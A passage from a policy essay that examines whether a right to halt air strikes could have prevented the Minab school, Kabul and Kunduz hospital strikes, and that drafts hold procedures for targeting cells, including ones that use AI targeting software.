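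The analyst may have nothing to refuse either. Nobody has ordered the analyst to drop the bomb, and the analyst's own work on the target may be finished by the time the bicycles appear in the picture. American workplace law has a similar gap for employees who stop other people's work. Refusal lets people avoid taking part in something they believe is wrong, but the strike may still go ahead on schedule.

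The law does give doubt some weight earlier in the process. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The Protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and that a place such as a house or school is not in military use. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual to require decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

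These rules govern how the decision-maker handles a doubt only after someone has raised it. They do not entitle a junior analyst to delay the strike until the decision-maker has heard the doubt. A few bicycles also do not necessarily make it apparent that the strike would be unlawful, because the children may have left hours ago, or a worker may have dumped the bicycles there.

A hold would give the force time to carry out the verification that the law already requires, including any feasible check that someone had skipped. The analyst could call the hold without accusing the commander of giving an unlawful order. If a drone then showed children in the yard, the commander would have to reconsider the expected civilian harm and cancel or suspend the strike if that harm was excessive. If the drone showed the rockets and nobody nearby, the lifting authority could let the strike proceed.

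## Which mistaken strikes a halt right could have stopped

A hold leads to a further check only if somebody calls it. Nobody stopped the American strikes on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, a family in Kabul in 2021 or a school in Minab in 2026 before they killed civilians. Each was a missed halt, meaning a mistaken strike that nobody halted, but that doesn't show that a halt right would have prevented any of them. Four questions help to judge this for any mistaken strike:

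1. Did anyone who could reach the targeting cell have grounds for doubt?
2. Did that person recognise them?
3. Was there time to stop the strike?
4. Would the people carrying it out have obeyed a halt?

A halt right helps only when someone receives the evidence against a strike, understands it and has time to act, but an ordinary objection might not stop the strike. In the warehouse case, the right would not help an analyst who never receives the picture of the bicycles, mistakes them for scrap metal, or spots them only as the bomb lands. It adds little if the operations desk already stops whenever an analyst objects. It matters most to an analyst who sees the bicycles, understands what they mean and has an hour left, but can only tell a supervisor.

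That analyst lacks the authority to halt the strike. In the other situations, somebody lacks knowledge or gets it too late, and a rule about who may halt a strike can't fix that. The two problems are easy to confuse after a disaster, because a warning that somebody wrote down can look like one that somebody ignored.

### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

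The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single site, but by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separating it from the compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

An American analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry.

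The analyst recognised grounds for doubt but could not reach the people who approved the strike almost seven years later. By then the doubt was recorded only in a note in a system that did not feed the target list. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials suggested that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to question the target.

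CNN's reporting in July complicates the conclusion from this evidence that the people approving the strike had no grounds to halt it. Both of the military's target databases carried warnings that staff had to update information about Iranian targets before using it, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts updated high-priority ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and did not get to many of the others, including the school. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to two sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

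If CNN's sources are right, some people in the targeting process had grounds for doubt because they could have known that nobody had checked the building recently, though they may have had no sign that it was a school. Under a rule that accepts a missed check as grounds for a hold, an analyst could have asked for a current image of the site. An image from December 2025 appeared to show people playing in the schoolyard. There was time to look at it because this was a deliberate strike.

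Such a hold probably would not have lasted. The commanders had already set aside the same warning, and if they also had the authority to lift the hold, they could have lifted it for the same reason. The hold would have made a difference only if the rule had required a current image before anyone could lift it.

There were also probably too many outdated entries for analysts to call a separate hold on each, but one hold could have covered every low-priority target whose entry nobody had updated. Those were presumably the targets that could best wait. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the headquarters running the war, might disagree about the school. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that he testified in May that it was on an active cruise missile base.

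### The unpublished inquiry

CNN's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not released the findings that could confirm or correct their account. It is also unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting by outside intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

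An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and the command has held them since. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally fully review the intelligence after such a strike, but as of early July nobody had asked it to, according to Cohen. A US official told CNN that the Pentagon intended the officer's investigation to replace that review. The official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and involved several possible missteps.

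Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike. CNN's sources thought the interviews could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

More than two dozen senators demanded the findings in July, and Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date. The Pentagon had not announced one by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. Cooper told the Senate in May that an American bomb may have destroyed the school, the Miami Herald reported, but President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible.

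In September the UN mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission saw reasonable grounds for treating the strike as an indiscriminate attack by American forces, and therefore as a war crime. The White House rejected the report. If the mission is right about the aim point, the missiles went where planners had sent them, and a person tracking their flight would have seen nothing wrong. The people best placed to stop the strike were those who handled the target's entry beforehand.

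### Software or human error

Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered intelligence and built the target lists over many years. The sources think software would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it could have compared satellite pictures or found the school through an internet search. Klare notes that critics of the campaign instead attribute targeting errors in Iran to overreliance on AI.

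Other writers reject the choice between the two. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) faults the Pentagon's process for selecting targets and argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise suggests that AI amplifies existing failures and did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the strike. Former officials quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) say the systems largely worked as programmed but the people using them may be unable to keep up.

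The evidence for an old human error is strong. The Defense Intelligence Agency's label for the building dated from when it was part of the base, according to Just Security, and the missed note was from 2019. The software may still have contributed, since a tool that presents an old entry as a current recommendation can make the entry look more reliable than it is. Outsiders can't tell how much this mattered in Minab without the Pentagon's findings.

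David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person who relies on the same outdated entry as the software is not an independent check. Showing the date of the last image that anyone examined on every target nomination would help more, because a reviewer could then see a reason to call a hold.

### Kabul

On 29 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in the courtyard of a Kabul house. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, including seven children.

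A suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport three days earlier, and the military expected another attack. Drone crews and analysts followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They mistook the water jugs he loaded into it for explosives, as Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* recounts.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike. He told reporters that November that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but that viewers could easily miss the child if they weren't looking for one. CNN had reported in September that the CIA warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, only seconds before the missile hit.

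Those few seconds were almost certainly too short for a halt right to help. The missile was laser-guided, so its operator could in principle have steered it away from the house. But the warning had to pass from one agency to another and then to the operator, who had to understand it and react.

Someone in the strike cell, the group running the attack, could have called a halt within two minutes. But nobody there recognised the child in time, so they probably would not have used a right to halt the strike.

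The team had much more time earlier in the day, while Ahmadi was driving around the city and loading the jugs. Said blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. Once people thought they were following a bomber, each stop and each container seemed to fit. They had grounds for doubt for hours because they could not see inside the containers, but they did not treat the contents as an open question.

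It is hard to know whether the others would have respected a hold, because it would have delayed an attack on what they believed was a bomb meant for a crowded airport. Holding until somebody identified the containers might have seemed reckless, even though it would have been justified.

A Just Security article suggests that software may have matched Ahmadi's movements with those of past car bombers and nominated the car as a target. The article offers no direct evidence for this and acknowledges that outsiders can't know how the military selected the car.

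### Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship, which circles its target while firing cannon, attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. At least 42 people died. The crew was supposed to hit a building about 400 metres away that Afghan forces believed the Taliban had taken.

MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to the American military, which had put the hospital on the no-strike list. But the gunship had taken off early to help troops under fire, and the crew did not have the list on board. The aircraft's equipment for sending video and electronic messages then failed. These details come from the military's own investigation. General John Campbell, the commander in Afghanistan, summarised it in November 2015, and US Central Command released an edited version the following April.

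The crew thought someone had fired a missile at the aircraft and moved farther away, which made its sensors less accurate. The target's coordinates now led to an empty field. The crew searched nearby for a building that matched the description they had received from the ground and chose the hospital.

When the gunship moved closer again, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building. The crew noticed the mismatch and asked the American controller on the ground for a better description. The controller's team could see neither building and relied on what Afghan forces told them. The controller's description also seemed to fit the hospital, so the crew kept the hospital as the target, although they had seen no hostile activity there.

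About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, but nobody realised the coordinates matched an entry on it.

The crew had grounds for doubt, recognised them and had time to ask. They controlled the guns, so they did not need anyone's permission to wait. A formal right to halt might have encouraged them to keep questioning the target, but the hold would probably have ended as soon as the controller repeated the same mistaken answer. They needed someone to check the coordinates against the no-strike list before they fired.

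The telephone calls are better evidence for a halt right. By Campbell's account, firing began at 2:08 a.m., and at 2:20 an American special operations officer at Bagram took a call from MSF reporting that the hospital was under attack. Headquarters and the American commander on the ground did not realise the mistake until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing. MSF's review lists repeated calls and text messages to military and government contacts in Kabul and Washington, and estimates that the attack lasted about an hour, roughly twice as long as Campbell said.

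If Campbell's times are right, 17 of the attack's 29 minutes came after the call. The hospital's staff were outside the military team, so they would not have held a halt right, but the officer who answered the phone could have. That officer would have needed to know which aircraft was firing and how to reach its crew. A clear right to call "check fire" on an outsider's word, and sort out the details afterwards, could have shortened the attack. It could not have prevented the first shots, and how many lives it might have saved is unknown.

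### What each failure needs

The three cases suggest different remedies, although Minab and Kunduz each contain more than one kind of failure.

| Type of failure | Case | What it needs | What a halt right could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge never arrived | Minab | Linked databases and a current image before approval | A hold because nobody has done a required check |
| Doubt arrived too late | Kabul | Someone assigned to question the target from the start | Very little in the final seconds |
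| Someone voiced a doubt and got a wrong answer | Kunduz | An answer from a separate source | Time to get that answer, and a quick stop if a warning comes during the attack |

Central Command has reportedly made changes that address the problem in Minab. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, the Maven targeting software can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. Staff also review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorises a strike. This secondhand account includes no results of the changes. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so a wrong entry can remain even after being flagged.

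Those databases are a large part of the problem. According to The Decoder, the older one dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. He was already struggling to fill these jobs in 2017, so a new link between databases may still leave too few analysts to check the data it carries.

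A halt right could help with old knowledge if analysts could place a hold on a database entry before anyone planned a strike based on it. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 could then have blocked use of the entry until someone answered the question. The hold would work only if it appeared in the official database, and someone would have to clear old holds regularly so people did not learn to ignore holds.

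After the Kabul strike, Said recommended adding a red team to the strike cell, meaning people whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. Such a person could have asked early in the day what else the containers might hold. Like the surgical time-out, a red team would not depend on anyone becoming suspicious first, but it could also turn into an empty routine. Said also wanted information shared better during a strike, which might have brought the CIA's warning to the operator sooner.

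Kunduz shows why whoever has the authority to lift a hold should not do so on the word of the person whose information is in doubt. The crew asked whether it had the right building, and people who couldn't see the building answered. Headquarters could have checked the coordinates against the no-strike list instead of relying on anyone's description. When friendly troops need help in a fight, there may not be time for a longer inquiry, but this check should take less than a minute if the list is at hand.

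### Larger sets of incidents

Three cases can't show how often a halt right would prevent a mistaken strike. These three became famous because they killed many people or contradicted official accounts, which also gave investigators and journalists more reason to look into them. They don't include smaller mistakes or strikes that somebody stopped.

Larger studies exist, but they sort incidents in other ways. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. In such cases, forces mistake civilians for combatants, or a civilian building for a military one. The same experts found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is some evidence that more care need not make a force less effective, though better training or intelligence could have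 improved both success and civilian harm rates.

The New York Times examined the Pentagon's records of civilian casualties from the American air war in the Middle East and found that the military had attributed only about 4 percent of cases to misidentification. The newspaper's reporters judged it a major factor in 17 percent of incidents at the sites they visited, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The difference from the Afghan figure may be partly due to the type of operation, but the newspaper's comparison suggests that the military also missed many of its own identification errors.

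None of these percentages is the share of strikes that a halt right could have stopped. In many cases of misidentification, perhaps nobody doubted the target. A halt right could also help where the military had identified the target correctly. If a warehouse does hold rockets, an analyst could still stop the strike because there are children in the yard.

A more useful study would look for cases like one in the newspaper's investigation. In November 2015, American forces in Ramadi, Iraq, saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a position they believed belonged to Islamic State. They struck the building, and a military review later found that the object was a child. The observers had recorded that they didn't know what the object was, and someone could have called a hold on that basis. It's unclear from the brief published account whether anyone treated the uncertainty as a reason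 for doubt, or whether there was time to look again.

A military force could ask everyone involved the four questions whenever it reviews a report of civilian harm. The answers would show how many mistaken strikes happened because people lacked knowledge and how many because someone with a doubt lacked the authority to act on it. But a force can review only the incidents it knows about. In May, Cooper told the Senate that the school in Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he was aware of in more than 13,600 strikes, although journalists and human rights groups had documented others.

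## Writing a halt rule for a targeting cell

No armed force appears to have adopted a general halt right for its targeting cells, although classified unit procedures could contain one. A drafter has no complete military text to copy. The closest text is an article on The Cove, the Australian Army website, which sets out five draft procedures for units that receive target recommendations from software. They are one author's suggestions for discussion, and the Army has not adopted them as doctrine. They add a second approving officer, predetermined questions and better records, but none lets a junior member of the cell stop a strike.

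The choices in such a rule depend on one another. A commander can let many people call holds if each hold causes little disruption and somebody answers it quickly.

### Who may call a hold

The narrowest rule lets only the people in the room and the crew call a hold. The commander knows them and can train them together. But the evidence often comes from people outside that group. In the scenario on The Cove, an allied country's intelligence staff have spent sixteen hours building a picture of life around the target. The commander has met none of them and has ninety seconds to authorise the strike. Under the narrowest rule, these staff could not call a hold, even though they know the evidence best.

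Remote analysts are rarely on the aircraft's radio channel, so they also need a way to reach the crew. One solution is a hold desk, staffed around the clock, that takes calls from anyone with access to the target's folder or the live video. The desk should relay each hold to the crew before discussing it.

Extending the halt right to allied staff is politically harder. In many coalitions, each country's senior representative holds a "red card", which lets them keep their own forces out of a strike that would break national rules, but the other countries can still carry it out. A halt right would go further, because an Australian analyst could stop an American aircraft. The United States would probably refuse to give a foreign officer a veto, but a hold is easier to accept because it ends when somebody answers the analyst's question.

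The offshore rule lets contractors halt work, and a targeting cell may benefit from doing the same. An engineer from a software company could be the first to learn that a feed of satellite images has stopped updating. A hold does not direct force at anyone, which answers the objection that civilians should not direct combat. The company has a commercial reason to keep quiet about faults in its product, which is a good reason to give the right to call a hold to the individual engineer instead.

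A workable rule would let anyone who can see the evidence for a strike call a hold on it. The rule can then be much stricter about who may lift the hold.

### On what grounds

The rule could accept any doubt, or only doubts on a list. A list makes speaking up easier, because an analyst who can point to a listed item doesn't have to argue with a colonel about judgement. The list might include:

- Nobody has examined an image of the site that is recent enough for this kind of target.
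- Nobody has compared the target with the current no-strike list.
- There are signs of children, patients or displaced families.
- The coordinates and the description seem to match different buildings.
- Nobody in the cell can explain where the nomination came from.

Each command would have to decide what counts as recent. An image from last month may be good enough for a bridge, while one from an hour ago is useless for a truck.

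The first item would have covered the school in Minab if nobody had examined a recent image, and the fourth would have covered the hospital in Kunduz. But a closed list misses doubts that its drafters did not foresee. In the Kabul strike, the doubt that could have saved Zemari Ahmadi was about what his containers held, and no drafter would have thought to list water jugs.

The rule can use both approaches. A listed item would justify a hold without further explanation. For any other doubt, the caller would ask a question that evidence could answer, such as "What is in the containers?" An analyst who has lost track of why a building was chosen could ask why it is on the target list, and somebody in the cell should be able to answer.

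### What a hold stops, and for how long

A junior analyst's call to halt should put the strike on hold, and the commander should decide whether to cancel it. Signs of civilians, such as a few bicycles, rarely prove that a strike is wrong, and people are probably more willing to speak up when they are only asking for time. But if a launcher will be gone in ten minutes, an eleven-minute hold cancels the strike. After release, a hold works only if the operator can steer the weapon away, so before firing, the crew should choose an empty place to send it.

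The rule must also define which activities stop. On a rig, the work itself is dangerous, so everyone has to stop at once. In an air strike, the danger to people near the target mostly begins when the weapon leaves the aircraft. Staff can keep planning, and the aircraft can take off and fly towards the target, while somebody looks into the bicycles.

This is the military version of Toyota's fixed-position stop. Work continues until a cut-off, the last moment when an answer could reach the crew in time for the attack. If the question is still open at the cut-off, the crew does not release the weapon.

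A cut-off tied to the strike adjusts to the time available. A fixed limit of, say, ten minutes would be easier to remember, but it is needlessly short when a strike is six hours away and too long for a launcher that will be gone in four minutes. The second approving officer in the procedures on The Cove would work to a fixed limit, with each unit setting the maximum delay.

The main drawback of letting a crew take off before a question is answered is that they may fly into danger for an attack that never happens. If the route is heavily defended, the commander can delay take-off until the question is answered.

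The crew also needs to hear the hold in words it already knows, such as "continue dry" or "abort". The cell should avoid "hold fire", because its meaning varies between forces.

### When nobody answers in time

The rule has to specify what happens if a hold is still unanswered at the cut-off, because sooner or later the desk will be overloaded, a radio will fail or the only person who knows the answer will be asleep. This default matters more than any other choice in the rule. If the default is to go ahead with the strike, any of these failures can defeat a hold, and so can anyone who wants the strike, by answering slowly.

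Suppose a cell receives 20 holds in a day and answers 12 before the cut-off (the numbers are invented). If the other eight strikes go ahead by default, the force attacks eight targets despite unresolved doubts among its own people. The slow answers then endanger people near the targets, who can do nothing about staffing. If the eight strikes lapse instead, the commander loses eight attacks that day, most of them probably sound, and has a strong reason to put another officer on the desk.

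Toyota and the surgical protocol both use the second default, but there is a reasonable case against copying them. A commander could lose an important target because of a broken radio, and the law does not require certainty before an attack. A compromise would let the commander release the weapon with the question still open, but only by personally giving the order and acknowledging that nobody has answered the question. That would at least require a deliberate decision, but it could become routine, as bypassing the warnings about old intelligence may have done before Minab. It is therefore safer to limit this power to strikes that protect troops under fire.

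*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for UN talks, makes a legal argument that supports a strict default. Which precautions are feasible depends on circumstances, including time, but an armed force can't use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks if it chose a method of attack that left too little time for them. On this view, a cell could not justify ignoring a question about the warehouse by saying it had scheduled 300 other strikes that day. A launcher about to disappear into a tunnel is different, because the enemy sets the deadline.

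Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation, and the US government leaves more room to argue about what is feasible. Distinguishing planned strikes from others is still useful to a drafter, because a planned strike can usually wait, so the rule can be strictest there.

A lapsed strike should return to the target list with the question attached, and another attempt should need fresh approval. Otherwise staff could resubmit the warehouse an hour later without mentioning the question.

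### Who answers and who lifts

The officer who answers a hold needs to be free of other duties. The answer should also come from a different source than the one in doubt, as the Kunduz strike showed. The procedures on The Cove include five questions for a legal officer. The first is whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on the evidence the cell holds independently of the AI, and that is a good standard for targets nominated by software.

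Letting the officer who wanted the strike lift the hold is risky, because that officer has the strongest reason to accept a weak answer. Group leaders at NUMMI undermined the andon cord in this way. A unit might still choose that officer, who is accountable for the attack and knows the consequences of a delay. A small unit may have nobody else.

The rule can avoid much of this conflict by separating two decisions. An officer who neither nominated nor approved the target decides whether the question has been answered and, if it has, lifts the hold. The commander cannot declare the question answered, but still decides whether to strike in light of the answer. If a drone shows children in the yard, the officer does not cancel the strike, but the commander has to reconsider the expected harm before going ahead.

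The officer who lifts holds will not stay independent of the commander if the commander writes that officer's performance review. The officer should report to somebody outside the group that wants the strike, such as the next higher headquarters. A ship or small unit could use a lifting officer at another base. If it loses contact with that officer, the commander might have to lift the hold alone and record why.

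In naval "check firing", only the caller can end the hold. That would be impractical when the caller is a remote analyst whose connection might drop. But the analyst should hear the answer and be able to object once if it doesn't address the question. For example, "The warehouse is on the validated list" does not answer a question about bicycles.

### Scheduled pauses and ready alternatives

A rule for planned strikes should include both a way to call a hold and a scheduled pause, because a hold depends on someone having a doubt, and the pause gives people a reason to look for problems.

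| Industrial feature | Counterpart in a strike | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore stop that everyone must obey | Anyone on the attack's radio channel can call "abort" | Most analysts are not on the channel |
| Fixed-position stop | Preparation continues to the cut-off, and the crew releases no weapon while the question is open | A car stays on the line, but a launcher may drive away |
| Team leader who comes when the lamp lights | A duty officer with no other task answers holds | Another agency may have the answer |
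| Surgical time-out | The team pauses before release, and each person checks a different source | The pause may become a ritual if the team does it hundreds of times a day |
| Handover to another crew | The force keeps watching, moves the strike to a later slot or chooses a smaller weapon | Drones and aircraft may be scarce |

A planned strike may need two pauses, one before take-off and another before weapon release. The last question in the legal officer's script, about what the officer would want to know with ten more seconds, would suit either. It is better than asking whether anyone objects because it implies that something is still unknown.

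The strike plan should include an alternative before anyone calls a hold. If the order already provides for the drone to stay and the strike to move to 2 a.m., an analyst who calls a hold is asking the commander to use the second option. If the order has no alternative, the same call sounds like a demand to spare the target. Havinga's water crews also found it easier to stop when an alternative was already planned.

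### What to record

During the strike, the record needs only one line giving the time, the question and the caller's position. Software can add most of the rest. The full record should include who answered, what source they used, who lifted the hold and what happened to the strike. It should also cover strikes that lapsed, which a copy of the offshore rule would leave out.

For strikes based on AI recommendations, the draft procedures on The Cove call for a record of the model, its confidence, the evidence used to check it and any warning about its training data. A higher headquarters would combine the records from different units, which could reveal, for example, that analysts in three places had questioned targets from the same old database.

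Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that records should support independent review as well as the military's own record-keeping. The unpublished Minab inquiry is a good example of why. A force could protect secrets and still send a copy of each hold record to an inspector outside the command the same day, before anyone knows whether the strike was a mistake.

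### When troops are under attack

Troops under fire have the strongest claim to an exception, because they may die while somebody checks. The simplest exception, covering every strike in support of troops in a fight, would be too broad. It might have covered the attack on the Kunduz hospital, because the gunship had taken off to help troops under fire.

A narrower exception would apply only when fire is coming from the target itself and someone who can see it confirms this. The commander on the ground could then request the strike while a question is still unanswered, but would have to acknowledge that question over the radio. The crew should still be free to wait, as Houston Cantwell's flight did in Afghanistan.

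Even then, the cell should at least compare the coordinates with the no-strike list. The commander should know about any match before deciding, though a match would not always forbid the attack, since a protected building can lose its protection if fighters shoot from it.

Commanders will probably want the exception to cover expected attacks too. The Kabul strike is a reason to refuse, because the expected bomb did not exist. If it had, many people could have died during the wait. The rule could allow a shorter hold in such cases, but somebody should still have to address the question.

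### A planned strike with six hours left

The following timeline is constructed. The crew is due to bomb the warehouse at 10 p.m., and the cut-off is ten minutes earlier.

| Time left | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 h | An analyst sees four children's bicycles in a new image and calls a hold. The question is "Are there children in the warehouse?" Preparation continues. |
| 5 h 50 min | The hold desk warns the planners and requests a drone. An analyst who did not work on the folder starts going through older images. |
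| 4 h 15 min | The older images show bicycles on six of the last ten days. |
| 3 h 30 min | The drone arrives. Three children come out and ride away. One bicycle stays by the door. |
| 1 h 30 min | The aircraft takes off. The crew knows about the hold. |
| 45 min | Nobody else has come out. The lifting officer decides that the question is still open, because the fourth bicycle may belong to a child who is inside. |
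| 10 min | The cut-off arrives without an answer. The crew turns back and the drone stays. |

The hold was in place for nearly six hours before it delayed anything. If a fourth child had ridden away and the drone had shown no sign of anyone else, the lifting officer might have lifted the hold and the strike could have gone ahead on schedule.

The default matters even for a slow strike, because six hours of careful searching still did not produce an answer. If the default had been to go ahead, the crew would have bombed a building that might have had a child inside. Because the default is to halt, the target goes back to the list and the drone keeps watching. If a caretaker's family comes out in the morning, the commander has to reconsider the strike. If the fourth bicycle turns out to be broken, the force has lost a night, and somebody may have moved the rockets.

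The timeline also shows the value of a precise question. A vaguer one, such as "Is this still a valid target?", would have let the desk reply that the target was on the list.

### A fleeting target with four minutes

In this second constructed case, a rocket launcher comes out of a tunnel, and the cell expects it to be back inside in four minutes. An order takes ten seconds to reach the crew, and the weapon takes 30 seconds to reach the launcher, so an answer must arrive within three minutes and 20 seconds of the launcher's appearance.

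| Elapsed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | A drone shows the launcher beside a road. An aircraft starts preparing to attack. |
| 0:40 | An analyst watching the video sees small figures nearby and calls, "Hold. Are those children?" |
| 0:50 | The controller tells the aircraft to continue dry. A second viewer, assigned at the start of the shift, looks at them through another camera. |
| 1:30 | The second viewer sees an adult and two children walking away from the launcher. |
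| 1:50 | The aircraft is ready. Without the hold, it would release its weapon now. |
| 2:40 | The three people are well outside the area that the weapon is likely to affect. The lifting officer lifts the hold, and the commander confirms the strike. |
| 2:50 | The aircraft releases the weapon. |
| 3:20 | The weapon hits the launcher. |

The hold lasted two minutes but delayed the attack by one minute, because for more than half of that time the aircraft was not ready.

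This worked only because everyone had a role before the launcher appeared. The analyst was on the right channel, the second viewer was waiting, and the lifting officer was listening. If the analyst had needed to call a desk in another building, the aircraft might have fired before the message arrived. A cell that can't keep these people on duty should not count on holds to make its fastest strikes safer.

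If the family had stayed beside the launcher, the answer would have been yes, and the commander would have had to decide whether destroying the launcher justified the expected harm, perhaps because it was about to fire on a town. A hold makes sure that the commander knows about the children, but the decision is still the commander's. If the picture had been too blurred to tell, the strike would have lapsed at 3:20. The drone could have kept watching the tunnel mouth for a planned strike later, though the launcher might have fired again first.

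If the cell had only 90 seconds to authorise the strike, as in the scenario on The Cove, a call at 0:40 would have left 50 seconds at most. The second viewer took 40 seconds to identify the children. With so little time, most of the protection has to come from limits the commander set in advance, such as a ban on attacks beside a busy road.

### What to add when software ranks the targets

Staff can't question software as they could an analyst, so each target nomination it makes should show where the information came from, the date of the newest image a person has examined, and whether anyone has checked the target without the software. An analyst who lacks clearance for a secret source could still see the source's type and age.

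In one procedure described on The Cove, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any flag on the source of the data. The commander repeats each element before authorising the strike. This makes it harder to approve a target without noticing a flag on its data.

The confidence score in the article's scenario is 0.94. Taken at face value, that means six wrong recommendations in every 100, or about 20 a day at the reported pace of 340 targets a day in Iran. The score may also measure only how well a building matches its database entry, in which case it could be very high even when the entry is ten years out of date. The date of the last image would be a better warning.

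A second procedure lets staff flag a recommendation if it came from an ally, if the origin of the model's training data is unknown, or if the model was recently updated. The flag changes the paperwork and the later review, but it does not stop the strike. If the data's origin is unknown or the model was recently updated, a halt rule could automatically hold the strike until somebody checks the target independently. Holding every allied recommendation would probably stop too much of a coalition's work.

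Recent updates matter because a commander's experience with the old version of a system may be a poor guide to how the new one performs. Foreign Policy In Focus cites a Reuters report that Palantir had to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven, which had used Anthropic's Claude model during the Iran campaign.

Software can also undo a hold by accident. When Maven produces a new target list, a warehouse under a hold could reappear with a new number and no warning about the hold. The hold should attach to the place or person and appear in every list and database that includes them. If the doubt concerns a data source, one hold should cover all planned targets that rely on it. If the software can start steps in a strike by itself, a hold has to block the next step automatically.

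A halt rule doesn't help if reviewers have no time to examine the recommendations. Marijan, who studies military technology at the peace organisation Project Ploughshares, writes that commanders and operators need training, time, authority and institutional support to question a recommendation. A right to halt gives them part of that authority. The commander has to provide the time by adding reviewers or accepting fewer targets.

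### Suspending a whole tool

A hold stops one strike, or a few strikes with the same problem, until someone answers a question. Suspending a targeting tool could affect hundreds of strikes for weeks. An analyst who sees bicycles should not be able to suspend the tool, and a commander should be able to stop the strike on the warehouse without doing so.

Brian Hudson, a political analyst, proposed a "civilian stop rule" in Foreign Policy In Focus in 2026. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the software tool's use in comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would have to explain publicly what part the tool played. Suspension would not imply that anyone had committed a crime or that the software was at fault.

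Hudson compares this to an error budget in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its managers agreed to accept, engineers stop releasing new versions until they fix the problem. But the service usually keeps running, whereas Hudson's rule would take the tool out of use for some missions. A rule closer to an error budget would freeze updates and stop the military from extending the tool to new commands.

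The phrase "comparable missions" would need a definition. After Minab, it might have meant planned strikes on fixed sites, which would have left Maven available for strikes on moving launchers. But that scope could be wrong if the cause was an old database entry, because staff working without Maven might have used the same entry. Their slower work could have given someone time to notice the school, but suspending the use of unchecked entries would have addressed the fault directly.

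A more serious problem, as the unpublished Minab findings suggest, is who decides whether the evidence is credible. It may also take a long time to learn that a tool was involved. Marijan describes the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified him only in 2026, as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. If the military must first confirm both the harm and the tool's role, a suspension could be delayed for years. An outside body, such as an inspector general, would be better placed to start one.

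According to Hudson, the Red Cross recommends after-action reviews, and re-testing or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about reliability, safety or compliance with the law. This trigger is better in one respect, because it does not require a death. A halt rule could supply the evidence for such concerns. For instance, a command could agree in advance to suspend a data source after five confirmed errors in a week, and to keep it suspended until someone had checked a sample of its entries.

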